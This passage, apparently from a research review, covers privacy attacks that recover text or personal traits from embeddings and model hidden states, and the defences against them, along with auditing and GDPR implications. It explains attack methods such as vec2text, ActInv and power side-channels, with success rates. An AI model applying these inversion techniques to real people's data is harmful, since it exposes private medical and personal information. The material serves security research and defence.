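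They also ran an existing inversion method on translated embeddings of 50 emails from the defunct energy company Enron. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed information about 80% of the emails, which is much less than recovering the emails themselves. For example, an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" came back as a line about an employee's complaint to the public, with the company's name garbled. The method also needs many embeddings from the unknown model. In one test with 50,000 of them, 81% of translations were closest to the right target, but with 10,000 only 1% were.

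A deleted record may still be recoverable, because many vector databases only mark its embedding as hidden and leave it in the search index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) inverted such embeddings with vec2text and got a ROUGE-L of 0.21 out of 1. That is too low for the recovered wording to be reliable, but well above the 0.07 it got from scrambled copies of the same vectors.

### Hidden states sent between machines

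In split inference, a phone or laptop runs the first few layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. The server receives a hidden state for every token, which makes it possible to recover the text almost exactly. Yet designers often treat split inference as a privacy protection because the text itself never leaves the device.

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies a server that follows the protocol but tries to read the prompt. The attack, ActInv, starts with random input vectors for the whole prompt and adjusts them together until the first five layers turn them into the observed states. It then replaces each vector with the nearest token. On messages between patients and doctors, which averaged 112 tokens, it recovered 99.3% of the tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The lowest figure for any model was 92.1%. On shorter general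 questions, attacking the same Qwen model took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card.

Ordinary attention stores vectors for every past token, so its memory grows with the text. Some newer hybrid models replace part of this memory with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that compresses the conversation and is updated with each new token. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what can be learned about people from this state. They trained classifiers on states from people whose details they knew, then used them to predict other people's details without reconstructing the text.

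A small, noisy sample of the state was enough to predict private facts, the rules an application had given the model, and personal attributes such as age. The information remained after the conversation moved on to public subjects. Deleting a fact from the visible prompt doesn't remove it from a state the service keeps using, because each number in the state mixes contributions from many tokens.

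Fu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can infer a person's age without seeing any of these numbers. They used an ordinary account on a graphics processor divided between users, and inferred the age from the whole device's power consumption while the model processed harmless public requests. The attack needed many repeated requests and calibration within the same session. All the histories came from constructed tests or a synthetic dataset, so the experiment shows that the leak exists but doesn't measure how often someone could exploit it in a commercial service.

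### Vectors released for research

Hidden states can also reach outsiders through logs, caches and published datasets. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) recovered 94% of short GPT-2 inputs exactly from their unprotected states. Most of Bell's tests use an easier attack that picks from a list of candidate texts instead of generating text. The attacker runs each candidate through the model and chooses the one whose state is closest to the released state. This attack would suit someone who already has a document and wants to know whether it was among the inputs.

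A published steering vector should reveal much less about any one text, because it averages over many. It might still reveal whether a particular text was among them. Suppose hidden states vary independently and equally in d directions, and someone builds the vector by subtracting one average from another, each over n texts. An attacker can compare a candidate text's state with the vector by taking their dot product, after removing the overall average from the state. If the text was included, its own contribution exceeds the typical random variation by a factor of about

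√(d / 2n)

With d = 4,096 and n = 48, the factor is 6.5, which is high enough for the attacker to answer confidently. But real hidden states vary mostly in far fewer directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured about 60 in Llama, and with d = 60 the factor falls to 0.8, so the attacker would often be wrong. The risk depends heavily on the model and on how many texts went into each average. A vector made from a single pair of prompts doesn't have the protection of averaging.

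### Noise, rounding and secret keys

The simplest defence for stored embeddings adds random noise:

e′ = e + λε

where ε is a vector of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and λ sets the strength. Suppose an embedding of 768 numbers has length 1 and λ is 0.01. The noise moves the vector by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, which is a large distance. But a search compares the vector with one query at a time, and the noise changes each of those similarities by only about 0.01. Exact wording presumably depends on many small differences at once, so it suffers more.

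In their 2025 reproduction of vec2text, Seputis and Langerak found that a noise strength of λ = 0.01 gave the best balance between blocking reconstruction and preserving search. They warn that the strength needs precise tuning because too much noise can significantly damage search.

They also tested quantisation, which rounds each number to one of a limited set of values. If m is the largest number in the embedding, the 8-bit version is

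q = round(127e / m)

and the database recovers an approximate embedding as mq / 127. The table shows the effect on search and on vec2text. Search quality is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. BLEU is out of 100.

| Collection | Search quality before | Search quality after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
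| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Rounding reduced search quality by at most 2% and BLEU by 24% to 68%, but it probably didn't erase the text. The rounded vector still has 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, and a 32-token text needs only about 480. If the original has length 1, rounding also changes each number by less than 0.004, which is smaller than the typical change from noise at λ = 0.01. BLEU more likely fell because vec2text wasn't trained on rounded vectors. Seputis and Langerak acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train an inverter to handle it. This would be easy, since the attacker would only have to round the training embeddings too.

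Differential privacy adds noise with a mathematical guarantee. In the version for embeddings, a random procedure M must satisfy

P(M(e) is in S) ≤ exp(ε ‖e − e′‖) × P(M(e′) is in S)

for any two embeddings e and e′ and any set of outputs S. A small ε means that the output hardly reveals which of two nearby embeddings went in. Kim and colleagues tested this defence against Zero2Text, which builds a text token by token while querying the embedding model, and against ALGEN, which relies on a few leaked pairs. They express the strength as ε divided by d, the number of values in the embedding, so lower settings mean more noise. The table shows ROUGE-L out of 100 on medical abstracts with one of their two noise mechanisms. The other gave similar results.

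| Protection | Zero2Text | ALGEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 14.2 |
| ε/d = 4 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| ε/d = 1 | 22.9 | 11.2 |
| ε/d = 0.25 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Random noise without a guarantee | 9.7 | 8.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that standard defences are insufficient, noting that Zero2Text under the strongest noise that carries a guarantee does about as well as ALGEN with no defence. But ALGEN was a weak attack in these tests, and that noise cut Zero2Text's score by nearly half. If the last row is roughly the attack's score when the vector carries almost no information, Zero2Text kept only about a quarter of its advantage over that baseline.

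The formal guarantee was very weak even at that setting. The undefended scores match those for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose embeddings have 1,536 numbers, so ε/d = 0.25 means ε = 384. For two embeddings 0.01 apart, the probabilities could differ by a factor of e^3.84, or about 47. For embeddings 1 apart, the bound is too large to guarantee anything in practice.

The findings of the 2025 reproduction and the Zero2Text study are compatible. Seputis and Langerak tested an inverter trained on clean vectors, so small disturbances can easily cause it to make errors. Zero2Text, which has no such training, ranks candidate texts by similarity, and mild noise leaves much of that ranking intact, as it does in search. Kim and colleagues did not test quantisation. They also did not measure search quality, so their results don't show how much of the effective noise a search service could tolerate.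 *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) judges that only minimal disturbances are compatible with effective retrieval.

Secret transformations avoid the loss of search quality but can fail in other ways. One proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number, which anyone can undo by rescaling the vectors to length 1, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* points out. Another rotates all the vectors with a secret matrix R. Search still works perfectly, because

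(Re) · (Rq) = e · q

for every document e and query q. *Ghost Vectors* used this to scramble the deleted embeddings, then showed that anyone who finds R in the server's settings can reverse it and restore the attack in full.

Rotation may not be safe even when R stays secret, because it preserves all the similarities between vectors, which vec2vec relies on. In principle, vec2vec could treat a rotated database as the output of another unknown model, though Jha and colleagues did not test this. *SHARD* (2026) is designed to resist attacks that align one set of embeddings with another, but it does not claim end-to-end privacy. For deleted records, *Ghost Vectors* recommends encryption with keys that the operator regularly destroys. This gives stronger protection because no key remains to steal.

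### Protecting hidden states

Noise strong enough to protect hidden states tends to ruin the model's answers. Fan and Wang tested this on a small Qwen model. At their second-highest noise level, they still recovered 91% of the tokens in the medical messages. At the highest, they recovered under 3%, but the model's answers had also collapsed. When asked why some people enjoy horror films, it wrote about the expected value of an investment. Another common defence, setting the smallest 70% of the numbers in the hidden states to zero, still left 73% of the tokens recoverable.

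Their own defence, PriPert, adds noise to the prompt's hidden states to disrupt reconstruction as much as possible while changing the server's output as little as possible. With PriPert, the reconstructed horror-film question was gibberish, but the model still gave a sensible answer about why people like being scared. The server generates that answer, so it could learn the subject of the question by reading the answer. No amount of noise can prevent this if the answer is to remain useful.

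Bell tested 1,536 forms of Gaussian noise on single hidden states and found none that gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others, which its covariance matrix Σ describes. For small noise, the damage to the model's predictions is about

cost = ½ tr(FΣ)

where F records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

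On Mistral-7B, adding noise in directions that distinguish texts but should hardly affect predictions did not stop an attacker who knew those directions and gave them little weight. That attacker picked the right text out of 500 every time. An attacker who didn't know the directions succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% under other noise that harmed predictions equally. At that noise level, the model's predictions were already much worse.

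A short argument shows why spreading the noise out doesn't solve the problem. If the cost may not exceed K, all d directions share a total of 2K, so at least one gets no more than 2K/d. Two states that differ by ρ in that direction, measured by the effect on predictions, are then at least

ρ²d / 2K

apart in squared units of the noise. With d = 4,096 and both ρ and K equal to 1, this is 2,048, or about 45 standard deviations. An attacker could tell the two states apart with near certainty. Real texts don't have to differ in that worst direction, so, as Bell notes, the proof alone doesn't explain why all 1,536 attempts failed.

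Changing the model may work better. Bell trained a new kind of transformer that computes its predictions from a small, separate part of the hidden state, which leaves more room for protective noise elsewhere. This model achieved a compromise between privacy and accuracy that noise alone could not, but it predicted text less accurately than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) adds small trained components that remove information about the prompt from the states while preserving what the task needs, and reports reducing attack success by up to 35%. With that reduction, an attack that had recovered 99% of tokens would still recover nearly two-thirds.

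### One name or every fact

An accuracy that is more than enough for an attacker can be far too low for an auditor. An attacker who recovers 89% of the names in 10,000 hospital extracts has about 8,900 names. An auditor may need to recover all 20 important facts in a set of texts. If each fact has an 89% chance of being recovered and the errors are independent, the chance of recovering all 20 is 0.89²⁰, or about 10%.

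Attackers also tend to have an easier task than auditors. An attacker with a list of patients or diseases only has to choose from it, as Jha and colleagues did with their disease descriptions. An auditor looking for an unknown purpose has no such list, and Activation Oracles were much less accurate without one.

The usual accuracy scores, such as token accuracy and BLEU, don't reflect this difference. *PANOPTICON* (2026), a dataset of personal details for testing leaks, separately scores the share of named entities that an attack recovers, which comes closer to measuring the harm to people. An auditor would also need to know how often something important is missing.

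Many errors that would spoil an audit give the person little protection:

| Error in the reconstruction | Problem for an auditor | Protection for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or wrong small words, such as "in adults" | may change when an instruction applies | almost none |
| Slightly misspelt surname | an exact search fails | little, if the attacker has a list of names |
| Wrong sum or dose | the key fact is wrong | hides the figure, but not the person or subject |
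| Missing password or trigger code | the trigger remains unknown | strong for that item |
| Plausible invented details | false leads | some, if the attacker can't check them |

An attacker can also correct some of the wrong tokens. When Słowikowski and Majewski recovered the wrong token from a GPT-2 hidden state, the right one was usually near the top of the candidate list. With their fastest settings, they recovered only 35% of the web extracts without errors, but the reconstructions had an average character similarity of 0.80 to the originals. Someone looking for a name could learn a lot from a reconstruction that close.

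Invented details are the main exception, because they make every claim less certain. But this uncertainty protects people only from attackers who care whether a claim is true. Someone can still lose a job or be blackmailed over a false diagnosis attached to their real name.

### When the auditor needs the vectors too

Encryption and secret rotations don't have to hinder an auditor, because the company can share the key. But noise affects everyone who reads the stored copy, including the auditor. An auditor can recompute clean vectors with the model and the original texts, but not from noisy copies of latent training examples alone.

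Noise does less harm to audits that look for a pattern across many texts. If the noise in each vector is independent, averaging n vectors reduces it by a factor of √n. The Activation Difference Lens averages over 10,000 texts, which would reduce the noise a hundredfold. A company could therefore hide individual sentences and still let an auditor see a shift that all the vectors share. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these defence studies ran a reader on protected vectors. Defences that remove information about the prompt may be a bigger obstacle, because a monitor on the server could no longer detect what the user asked for.

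An audit can also disclose private text, because natural language autoencoders sometimes quote their input word for word. If the input is a message about an illness, the audit log may contain parts of it in plain English, even when the auditor never received the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the autoencoders' descriptions reveal traits the model can infer about a user, such as gender or occupation.

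The log may also contain mistakes about people. When Claude replied in Russian, the descriptions repeated the model's unfounded guess about the user's native language. In a real user's file, that would be a false statement about the person's background. Auditors can reduce these risks by using invented conversations where possible and deleting descriptions once they have tested the hypotheses drawn from them.

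### How the law may treat embeddings

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention embeddings, but it covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering cost, time and available technology.

The EU Court of Justice clarified the test on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The court held that such coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it, because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify who wrote the comments. But the Board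 could identify them, so it had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments.

Applying this to embeddings is an inference, since the case did not concern them. A hospital that stores embeddings alongside patient numbers can link each one to a patient, so they are very probably personal data in its hands. For a hosting company that sees only the vectors, whether they are personal data would depend on whether it could realistically invert them and identify someone from the result. Vec2vec weakens the argument that vectors are safe with anyone who doesn't know the embedding model, but its results on hospital records were uneven, so their status could differ between databases.

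The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a similar approach to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. The opinion covers trained models, but applying a looser test to a database of embeddings would be odd, because extracting data from embeddings is often easier.

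If embeddings are personal data, people can ask for their erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, and a company whose database only hides deleted vectors may not have complied. Under Article 34, a company doesn't have to tell people about a data breach if it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting it. Storing the data as ordinary embeddings probably wouldn't qualify, because inverting them requires no secret key.

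Security guidance is more explicit. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. The entry, which is not legally binding, lists embedding inversion as a way to recover source information and recommends fine-grained access controls. Elaasar and Lopes similarly recommend matching the access and retention rules for embeddings to the sensitivity of the source texts.
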